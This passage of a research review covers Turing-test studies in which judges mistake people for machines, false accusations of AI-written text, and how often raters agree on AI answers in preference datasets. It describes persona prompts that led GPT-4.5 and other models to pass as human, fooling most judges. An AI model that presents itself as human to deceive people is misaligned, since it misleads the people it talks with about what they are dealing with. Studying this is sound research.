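A judge in a three-party test needs no threshold, and simply picks the witness who makes the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of √2, which has to go into the formula. Judges picked the person over GPT-4.5 in 27% of games, so:

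d′ = √2 × z(0.27) = 1.414 × (-0.613) = -0.87

By the same formula, applied in reverse, judges with a d′ of 0.34 would pick the person over GPT-4 about 60% of the time in a forced choice. They would then call about 40% of the people machines, compared with 33% in the two-party test, though they would be no worse at the task.

| Test and machine | Format | People judged machines | Machines judged human | d′ |
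|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, bots | one witness | 27% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Jones and Bergen 2024, ELIZA | one witness | 33% | 22% | 1.21 |
| Jones and Bergen 2024, GPT-4 | one witness | 33% | 54% | 0.34 |
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-4o | one witness | 29% | 77% | -0.19 |
| Li and colleagues, voice systems | one witness | 30% | 16% | 1.51 |
| Jones and Bergen 2026, ELIZA, 15 minutes | forced choice | 17% | 17% | 1.36 |
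| Jones and Bergen 2026, GPT-5, 15 minutes | forced choice | 59% | 59% | -0.33 |
| Jones and Bergen 2026, GPT-4.5, 5 minutes | forced choice | 73% | 73% | -0.87 |

In the tests with one witness, the share of people judged to be machines varies only from 27% to 33%, while sensitivity ranges from slightly below zero to 1.51. The share can stay steady because a judge who is talking to a person has no machine to compare them with, so the verdict depends on what the judge expects of machines in general.

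The negative values matter most for understanding human judgement, because guessing would give zero. If all the judges had been guessing, the chance of GPT-4.5 winning 185 or more of its 254 games would be far below one in a billion. Each judge played only one game against GPT-4.5 with the persona, so a few gullible people playing many times could not have produced the result. Most of these judges made the same mistake independently.

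A d′ near zero does not prove that judges were guessing, because misleading cues can offset useful ones. In the Finnish final verdicts, where d′ was about 0.05, the two nearly cancelled out. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on style of language, and did somewhat better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal life.

### Objections to the recent tests

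Much of the criticism concerns the persona prompt, which raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 35% to 73%. In the earlier public test, GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on the prompt. Perhaps, then, the credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs instructions from someone, including ELIZA, and that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needs no prompt. Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not seem human without guidance on how to do it, even when told that this was the goal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to prompt the models into being indistinguishable from people.

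Segersven and Henttonen tried to keep the experimenter's skill from affecting the result by describing the experiment to ChatGPT and asking it to write the prompt. It invented a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who aims to come across as ordinary rather than clever or helpful. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used. This answers part of the objection, since the model can evidently write its own human persona when someone asks it to.

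The dependence on prompts is a reason for caution about the models' abilities, but it doesn't excuse the judges. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts. The change of prompt mainly affected its manner, and that was enough for judges to go from usually identifying the person to usually failing to.

Nobody gave the human witnesses similar help. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The test was therefore lopsided as a contest between people and machines. But with coached witnesses, it couldn't have shown whether judges can recognise ordinary people, who don't normally prepare a character before they chat with a stranger.

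The length of the games is a more serious problem. A later revision of *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that judges in a three-party test must divide their five minutes between two conversations, so each machine faces fewer questions than it would alone. It adds that time pressure may push people toward simpler strategies. Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute replication to address this, and they conclude that time pressure did not produce the original result.

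Extra time may have helped judges a little. Two machines appeared in both the five-minute and the 15-minute Prolific experiments. LLaMa-3.1's win rate was 65% with five minutes and 56% with fifteen, and ELIZA's was 27% and 17%. Either drop could be due to chance or to other changes, since participants in the longer games played four rounds instead of eight and could not finish early. GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence about the effect of time, because it is a different model from GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen think that games of an hour or more might be harder for machines, and there are too few long Finnish games to rule that out.

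*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* attributes the judges' errors to poor preparation. Jones and Bergen's participants switched between judging and being judged, took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for a right answer. The paper also questions the results because judges got worse as they played more games and nearly a quarter of them took ELIZA for a human. The decline was significant only in the Prolific group, and the judges received no feedback they could have learned from.

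Careless judges can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because random guessing pulls every win rate toward 50%. If all of ELIZA's wins came from judges guessing at random, nearly half the judges must have been guessing for it to win 23% of the time. If the same share guessed when they met GPT-4.5, the attentive judges must have picked it as the human more than 90% of the time for it to reach 73%.

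The critics' own experiment used a quiz, a bonus and a hidden human who cooperated with the judge. Judges found the person in 27 of 29 games against a model with no special prompt, and in 22 of 31 against a model instructed to act human. The second result is better than any that Jones and Bergen's judges achieved against a model with a persona. But the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is about four hundred times smaller than the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen used, so the better result may be due more to the weaker model than to the bonus. Even so, nine of the 31 judges (29%) mistook a cooperative, paid human for the machine. In the paper's simpler two-party version, only 44% of judges were right about the model with instructions. That version had no human witnesses, so its results can't distinguish poor judgement from a general tendency to answer "human".

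Practised or expert judges might do much better. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists, pay judges for accuracy or let them practise with feedback, all of which they list as future work. Experience did seem to help listeners judge voices. Li and colleagues report 79% accuracy among the listeners most familiar with AI and 64% among the least familiar.

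Some earlier three-party tests had very different results. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, judges with no time limit identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time in a 2025 experiment by Temtsin and colleagues. In a test by Restrepo Echavarría, judges identified GPT-4 in nine games out of ten after talking over WhatsApp for about seven minutes. These were also forced choices, so judges rarely mistook the person for a machine. Jones and Bergen note that the models were older. This may explain most of the difference, but the time limits and prompts also differed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Because the results conflict, *A Rigorous Turing Test* calls for a controlled study that follows Turing's original instructions. Until someone runs one, the high error rates of 2026 are best read as specific to lay judges facing a strong model with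 a good persona, rather than as a constant of human judgement.

The last objection, from *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, is that a machine can at best be as human as a human, so a score above 50% proves that something was wrong with the experiment. The paper makes this objection to the 2024 GPT-4 study, but it doesn't apply there because that was a two-party test and GPT-4's 54% was well below the 67% for people. The objection is stronger against GPT-4.5's 73%.

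Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, one of them might win most of the time by being warmer or more talkative. Fifty per cent is the average over all such pairs, so a single witness can exceed it. GPT-4.5 with a fixed persona resembles one unusually convincing contestant who plays 254 games against a changing set of ordinary ones. Turing didn't limit the win rate to fifty per cent either. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his benchmark was the game between a man and a woman. A man who was good at that game could have won well over half the time.

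## Why do judges take people for machines, and do they make the same mistakes?

The main explanation is that judges expect people to write one way and machines another, and a real person's writing can be closer to what they expect from a machine. Most judges share some of these expectations, which lead them to make the same mistakes. Other expectations differ from judge to judge, and a good deal also depends on how a particular conversation goes.

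### Two mental pictures

In one of the undergraduate games at UC San Diego, a judge was 100% confident that a fellow student was an AI. The judge's reason, quoted in *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), begins "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving" and goes on to call the replies too robotic. Another judge was equally certain that GPT-4o was a person because it used texting abbreviations such as "hbu" and "prob". Both judges were wrong because they relied on a definite idea of what people do.

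Jones and Bergen attribute GPT-4.5's success to such ideas, and add that a witness can also do well by not matching the judge's idea of an AI. Results could therefore change quickly, because people's expectations of machines keep changing.

A made-up example shows how an outdated picture of machines can lead a judge to mistake people for machines. Suppose a judge believes that 40% of people make a typing error in a short chat, but only 5% of machines do. If the judge starts out undecided, an error raises the probability that the writer is a person to 89%, because the judge thinks errors are eight times as common among people (40/5). A chat without errors lowers it to 39%, because such chats seem somewhat less common among people (60/95). Now suppose somebody tells the machine to make errors, as the researchers did with the most convincing GPT-4o persona. The judge, who doesn't know this,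 takes the machine's errors as evidence that it is a person, and still takes a person's careful typing as evidence of a machine.

The reasons judges gave in Jones and Bergen's three-party games fit this account. The largest group, 27%, were about linguistic style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Another 23% were about the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many judges could give no reason beyond a feeling.

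Their questions gave them little other evidence. In 61% of games, the judge made small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models have learned from a lot of writing about what it is like to be human. Judges did better when they said things that don't normally come up in small talk. Few tried this, and those who did may already have been better judges.

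Judges were most often right when they cited how directly a witness answered questions or whether the witness lacked some piece of knowledge. Ignorance is a sensible sign of a person now that language models know so much. But a cue that works on average still fails for exceptional people, as it did in 1991 for Cynthia Clay because of her knowledge of Shakespeare. When Shah and Henry later showed new readers a transcript from the 2003 Loebner contest, an 11-year-old boy thought the hidden man was a machine "because he knows a lot".

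Warwick and Shah suggest several other habits that make people seem like machines, including provoking the judge, trying to control the conversation and using language the judge doesn't understand. In one of their 2014 games, a hidden woman tried a joke about left hands, and the judge called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Another judge called a man a machine after he gave a few short, disjointed replies, although the judge had been slow and given him little chance to say more.

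Explanations like these are easy to find after the event, and they don't all agree. Warwick and Shah also attribute some of Eugene Goostman's success to dominating conversations, which is close to one of the habits they blame for people's failures. They had noticed earlier that judges associate humour with machines, yet judges in the San Diego studies often gave humour as a reason for a "human" verdict. Judges' expectations may have changed as chatbots changed, but a few transcripts aren't enough to establish that.

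### Cues that mislead

People often don't know why they made a judgement, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of the cues they used. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, therefore measured those cues separately. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read from a pool of 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and Airbnb profiles, some written by real users and the rest by language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly only 50 to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for correct answers nor giving them immediate feedback raised accuracy above 52%.

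The researchers then compared the features that made participants suspect AI with those that were actually more common in AI profiles.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it AI | Odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetitive content | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words or rare word pairs | higher | lower |
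| First-person speech or family topics | lower | no clear difference |

The first two cues were valid, and a simple rule based on them alone would have been right 58.8% of the time. Participants lost that advantage by also relying on the others. A person who made grammatical mistakes or used unusual words was more likely to be mistaken for a machine, even though both were signs of a human author.

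Jakesch and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the mistakes. They trained software on the participants' verdicts, used it to produce AI profiles meant to seem human, and showed these to new participants. The new participants judged 65.7% of these profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles by real people. One group's errors predicted another group's, which is much better evidence for the mental-picture explanation than a list of reasons.

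A Czech experiment also supports this. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native speakers pairs of short texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Participants who received no feedback were right 55.4% of the time. They did better when the AI text was more formal and tightly connected than the human one, which suggests that they expected AI to write that way. They also seem to have expected people to write more readably, since their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when they found the human text easier to read. When they reported the highest confidence, they were wrong more than half the time.

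The other participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, and they averaged 65.1% correct. Most of the differences in style stopped affecting their accuracy, and their most confident answers became their most accurate. If correcting people's expectations removes errors, the expectations were probably causing them. It's unclear why feedback helped here and not in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. It may be because the Czech readers could compare two texts on the same subject, whereas Jakesch and colleagues' participants saw one profile at a time.

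### False accusations of using AI

Since 2023, people have faced the same mistake at school and at work. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. These are the teenagers' own reports, and some of the accusations may have come from detection software. Chambers and Kelley also describe autistic people who were accused, including a professor suspected over emails and a student who blamed her "formulaic" style. Their experiment tested an old software detector, so it can't show whether human readers suspect autistic writers more often.

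In most real disputes, only the writer knows whether they used AI. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that the Technical University of Munich rejected an application essay for a master's course as "too well written", and that a court upheld the decision. The applicant may well have used AI, but the same reasoning would also have counted against Clay, because it treats good writing as evidence against the writer.

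An experiment can avoid this problem by using only texts that people wrote. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed 940 Americans press releases under the names and photographs of invented freelancers. They edited half of the releases to sound like AI, using the wordiness and rare words that earlier readers had associated with it, such as "affable villagers" instead of "friendly villagers". Participants suspected AI in 35 to 42% of cases, depending on the group that the name and photograph suggested.

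That rate is probably higher than in ordinary life, because the researchers asked about AI use every time and had written half the texts to arouse suspicion. The consequences still look serious, because participants rated their willingness to hire a freelancer at about 75 out of 100 when they felt sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they felt sure AI had.

The evidence that human readers are biased against non-native writers is weak. Kadoma and colleagues found more suspicion of freelancers with East Asian names and faces (42.0%) than of those who appeared to be white Americans (35.1%), but the difference was not significant once the analysis included writing style. The well-known findings of bias concern detection software. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays from an English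 test for foreign learners, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, gives median error rates of 55.7% for non-native students and 3.2% for native speakers. However, *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech.

Teachers may make the opposite mistake from the software. *Style as a Confound* (2026) links the software's errors to simple sentences, repetition and a small vocabulary. In *ArguGPT* (2023), English instructors tried to tell learners' essays from GPT essays and were right 61.6% of the time, but they recognised the weaker human essays more easily than the stronger ones. If that pattern is general, learners who write well are more likely to be mistaken for machines by teachers than by software, and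 the reverse is true of learners who write simply.

Other readers associate AI with bad writing. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that in 4.4% of them the reviewer suspected AI had written the book. Some reviewers cited concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic books. Nobody knows how many of these books AI wrote, but a reader who uses the term as a general complaint will also apply it to dull books written by people.

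People's suspicion depends heavily on the setting. Andras Molnar, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, says that some instructors have become overzealous and see AI in writing that may be entirely human, while people outside universities may hardly think about it. When researchers ask readers to look for AI, the error rate can be very high. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters assessed 30 texts that people had written without AI. They judged 13 to be AI-written, 12 to be a mixture and only five to be human. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese survey by Zaitsu and colleagues in which participants recognised human text only 31.5% of the time.

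### The hidden human's share of the blame

The judges may not be entirely at fault, since some hidden humans may really write like machines. Robin Hill, a computer scientist and philosopher, complains that commentators have ignored the hidden human's role in the test. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, she asks whether hidden humans may lie, sulk or refuse to answer, and whether they can win or lose. The organisers presumably want natural behaviour, but the situation is not natural. Hill argues that nobody is running a conscientious test if the instructions differ from one test to the next.

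Shah and Henry suspected that boredom, tiredness and the contest setting had made the hidden humans of 2003 write stiffly. One of their transcripts makes this plausible. The hidden woman wrote "Hello. Who are you?" and, when the judge asked why they should answer, sent the same line again. When the judge later asked where her personal confidence lay, she replied "Words." A chatbot of the time could have produced either reply. At the Royal Society in 2014, the hidden humans' conversations were also much shorter on average than the machines'.

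A little more effort may help writers convince judges that they are human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw 1,999 pairs of documents and chose the one they thought a human had written. In each pair, one writer had seen a warning about AI detection and the other hadn't. The judges chose the warned writer's document 54% of the time, a real but small effect.

Tiredness or carelessness among the hidden humans can't fully explain the mistakes. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, real users had written their profiles to impress employers, dates or guests, with no test in mind, and readers still took nearly half of those profiles for AI. A hidden human's behaviour also counts against them only if it matches what the judge expects of machines. Some judges in the contests thought short answers seemed mechanical, but language models tend to write at length, as they did in the Turing Hotel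 group chats. A judge who knew this would treat brevity as a sign of a person.

### Do other readers make the same mistake?

Showing the same conversation to other people can show whether they make the same mistake as the judge. Shah and Henry did this with four transcripts from 2003, including three in which the judge had mistaken a hidden human for a machine. Each of their 99 readers (46 children aged 8 to 12 and 53 adults) read one transcript and labelled both parties without knowing which was the judge.

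| Conversation | Readers | Called the hidden party a machine | Called the judge a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 2 and the hidden man | 31 | 19 (61%) | 14 (45%) |
| Judge 4 and the hidden man | 25 | 4 (16%) | 19 (76%) |
| Judge 7 and the hidden woman | 19 | 10 (53%) | 11 (58%) |
| Judge 4 and the program Jabberwock | 24 | 21 (88%) | at most 5 (21%) |

More than half of the readers repeated the mistakes of Judges 2 and 7. Hardly anyone repeated Judge 4's mistake, even though Judges 2 and 4 had misjudged the same man. In Judge 4's conversation, the man teased the judge for coming by car and recommended the local buses, while the judge gave answers such as "By car" and "Too far." Three-quarters of the readers decided the judge was the machine. So a person can seem human in one conversation and mechanical in another, partly because of what the other party says.

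However, the percentages for the two parties are not independent. In the three conversations between people, 31 readers gave 33 verdicts of "machine", 25 gave 23, and 19 gave 21, so most readers apparently assumed that each conversation contained one machine. The hidden man who talked with Judge 4 may have scored well mainly because the judge scored so badly. Shah and Henry had also chosen these transcripts for the judges' surprising scores, and had their readers discuss the film *I, Robot* beforehand.

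Two larger studies used conversations with language models. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 students 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's public website, and about ten students read each one. The students judged real people to be machines 42% of the time, but judged the best GPT-4 persona to be a machine only 22% of the time. They agreed with the original judge on just 55% of transcripts, barely above the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

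In the 2025 study, both groups came from the same pool of undergraduates. Fifty readers each judged 50 transcripts. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the judges who had held the conversations, but the difference was not significant. Readers called the real people human 73% of the time, and the GPT-4o persona that used slang and made spelling mistakes 84% of the time. They agreed with the original judge on 68% of transcripts, a higher rate than in 2024. Rathi and colleagues think that people with similar backgrounds have similar ideas of how humans and AI behave, which would explain the increase.

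The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.429 for this agreement, which doesn't fit the 68%. The accuracy figures imply that the original judges said "human" in about 51% of games and the readers in about 56%, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.68 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50), or 0.36. A kappa of 0.429 would require about 71% agreement. The paper's kappa for agreement among the readers themselves, 0.544, has the same problem. It would require about 78% agreement, but the paper reports that readers disagreed 32% of the time.

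Both groups were right more often than not, so some agreement was inevitable. If their errors had been unrelated, their accuracy on people and on machines would have led them to agree on about 54% of transcripts. The other 14 percentage points come from both groups reacting the same way to particular conversations. They agreed partly because nearly everyone correctly recognised ELIZA as a machine, and partly because they made the same mistake about the slangy persona. These figures combine judgements of people and machines, so they don't show how often a reader repeated a judge's mistake about a person.

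Judges' most clearly shared errors are about style. Most people seem to expect humans to write casually and machines to write formally, so they mistake formal people for machines and casual machines for people. Other errors vary more between judges. Some of Jakesch and colleagues' participants took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a poor AI, while others took them as a sign of a fallible human. Judge 4's verdict on the hidden man also seems to have been largely personal.

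Even when judges' mistakes are mostly individual, the few they share can cause most of the error in their pooled verdict. Jakesch and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, and found a value of only 0.07. If readers call half of the profiles AI, two of them will agree on 53.5% of profiles instead of the 50% expected by chance. If each reader is right 51.7% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 1,001 readers will be right about 86% of the time. With a kappa of 0.07, and assuming that profiles vary along a bell curve in how human they seem, the same majority will be right only about 55% of the time.

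## How often do people agree on which AI answer is better?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers typically choose the same one 60 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That range has hardly changed since 2020, and it includes the 68% agreement between Turing-test judges and later readers of their conversations.

### The early figures

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts by a language model. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers on 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summary choices. Chance alone would produce only 25% agreement if the four options were equally popular. Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, turns the researchers' 60% into (0.60 - 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, which is equivalent to about 73% agreement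 on a choice between two. The low agreement still complicated quality control, because a labeler who disagrees with a researcher may be careless or may just have a different opinion.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues, gives the most detailed early figures on agreement. Labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post on a nine-point scale. The researchers counted two people as agreeing if they favored the same summary, however strongly, and left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The gap is within the margin of error. It may also reflect how the researchers trained and selected labelers, since they gave them feedback on practice comparisons and kept only those who agreed with them often enough.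 Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries by the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion may have helped one researcher notice details they had missed, or one may have given way to the other.

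Labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, agreed at similar rates. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they screened for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups. These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening evidently didn't produce the agreement.

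Anthropic's figure from the same year is much lower. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues report that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, which they call poor. They let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for how well they wrote, without checking whether their judgments matched anyone else's. Ties on the crowdworkers' side can't explain the low figure, because the data included only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

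### Later datasets and the treatment of ties

Agreement rates in later projects mostly fall in the same range, although these projects recruited different kinds of people. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used crowdworkers, *RMB* (2024) used students, and *HREF* (2024) used native English speakers with a university degree. In *HREF*, agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task categories.

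In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69% and 67% of comparisons, respectively. Agreement fell to 62% when they had to combine the two in a single preference, presumably because some gave more weight to safety than others did. RMB's students agreed far more often about harmlessness (86%) than about helpfulness (70%), but Safe RLHF found no such gap, so these results don't establish that harm is generally easier to judge.

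Three people labelled every sample in *SocialArena* (2026), choosing from four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of samples, and exactly two agreed on 52.5%. The other figures measure agreement between two raters, so the comparable number is the average share of rater pairs that agree. All three pairs match when everyone agrees, and one of the three matches in a two-to-one split, so the average is 39.2 + 52.5/3, or about 57%. If the four labels were equally popular, that would be a kappa of about 0.42, slightly below the 0.46 for 73% agreement between two options.

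How researchers count ties can change the measured agreement rate by more than 20 percentage points. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students labeling each pair. The students could choose answer A, answer B or neither. The two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs. Counting "neither" as a match for any choice raises agreement to 81%.

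Leaving ties out, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives a third figure. On 22% of pairs (81 minus 59), exactly one student chose "neither". Since "neither" made up 20% of all choices, both students must have chosen it on about 9% of pairs. On the remaining 69%, both students preferred one of the answers. They preferred the same one on 50% of all pairs (59 minus 9), and 50/69 is about 72%. A researcher could therefore report 59%, 72% or 81% agreement from the same labels.

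| Source | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | labelers, ties left out | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | screened labelers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | unscreened labelers | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | researchers and crowdworkers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | crowdworkers, one combined label | 62% |
| *RMB*, 2024 | students, helpfulness | 70% |
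| *HREF*, 2024 | each rater and the others | 67% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | students, "neither" counted as a choice | 59% |
| *SocialArena*, 2026 | three raters, four labels | 57% |

People also disagree when they score answers one at a time. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 paid workers score 900 AI answers on how well they supported the user's agency. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and uses the same scale. On average, a worker's agreement with the mean score of the other workers was 0.320, while the agreement of OpenAI's model o3 with the workers' mean was 0.583. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it and the workers differed. They suggest the workers may have known too little or hurried, but o3 may also just have followed the written criteria more literally.

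### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement would reveal how often raters are right if two assumptions held. Suppose every pair has one truly better answer, and each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 - q)²

If q is 84%, this gives about 73% agreement. Agreement of 63% implies a q of about 75%. On this reading, about one in six InstructGPT labels and one in four Anthropic labels were wrong. The Anthropic estimate also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers were equally good. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right only 63% of the time.

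Data from Stiennon and colleagues allow a partial test. Labelers who agree with each other 72% of the time should each be right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three should be right about 92% of the time. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, as their agreement with each other implies, they should have agreed with the majority on about 79% of comparisons. They agreed with it on 77%, close to the prediction and up from 72% with a single labeler. Much of the disagreement over summaries therefore does seem to cancel out when researchers pool labels.

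The test could not have detected a mistake that labelers and researchers share. The formula gives 73% agreement whether q is 84% or 16%, because raters who are usually wrong agree as often as raters who are usually right. If the worse answer in one pair out of five has an appealing feature that leads each rater to choose it 84% of the time, agreement stays at 73% but average accuracy drops from 84% to 70%. This worry is realistic, because Bai and colleagues, who had not expected Anthropic's crowdworkers to check facts, reported that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

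Even without shared mistakes, the formula overestimates accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. If raters are always right on half of the pairs and guess at random on the rest, they agree 75% of the time and are right 75% of the time. The formula would put their accuracy at 85%.

The assumption that there is a truly better answer is at least as doubtful. If 84% of people like short answers, 16% like long ones, and everyone reports their taste accurately, two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time. Researchers can't use the agreement rate alone to tell this group from one in which everyone wants the same thing but chooses wrongly one time in six. They also have to look at what raters disagree about, or ask the same rater again.

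### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of answer pairs for which they could obtain each rater's choices. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each, who scored every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair "diverging" if raters favored different answers, ignoring pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

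The 39% is hard to compare with the earlier figures because a larger panel has more chances to include a dissenter. If four raters each had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer, they would be unanimous on only half of the pairs. The weighted kappas, which count a large disagreement as worse than a small one, were 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues then read a sample of diverging pairs from each collection and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

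| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | two recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | how technically to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
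| Safety | whether to list ways to punish a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | a video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | how to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | two wrong answers about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The PostgreSQL request shows how an unclear task can lead careful raters to disagree. One answer described itself as a database server, and the other started to behave like one. Both readings are reasonable, and the person who wrote the request could have said in one sentence which they meant. The last row covers false or broken answers, whose faults some raters may have missed or forgiven. Raters are most likely to have made actual mistakes in this category.

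Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of it. But the sample was small, and the three researchers who classified it agreed with each other only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They also inferred raters' reasons from the texts. If one answer is long and the other short, length is an obvious explanation for disagreement, but the raters may have been undecided for another reason or not paying attention.

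*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read, gives some evidence of indecision. It reports that raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, although rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed. Going back and forth may mean the two answers were close, in which case the final choice is weak evidence of the rater's taste.

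Dsouza and Kovatchev had their students do the task twice, once comparing two answers and once scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5. Overall agreement was much the same in both versions, so the study doesn't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores. But very few pairs strongly divided students in both versions. The overlap between the two sets of divisive pairs was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same pairs. This suggests that disagreement didn't come mainly from the pairs themselves, since the same pairs would then have divided students in both versions.

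Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the pairs. The models agreed with each other more than the students did. The models' choices of the better answer were moderately correlated with the students' choices, but the two groups agreed little on how much better it was. Who labels the pairs and how they do it therefore seem to matter more than which pairs they see.

### Would a rater make the same choice again?

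Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each student's judgments across the two methods. A student's choice between two answers matched the choice implied by their own separate scores on only 60% of pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie under one method, which is unsurprising, since someone may give two answers a 4 and still slightly prefer one. But in 12% of cases, the student favored one answer when choosing and the other when scoring. Two different students favored opposite answers in 14% or 19% of cases, depending on the method, so students were only somewhat more consistent with themselves than with one another.

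*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the question stayed the same. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, and one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. Where they had first called an answer "much better", they repeated the choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few cases, that gap could be due to chance. Some of the mismatches may have been changes to "about the same", which is less serious than a reversal.

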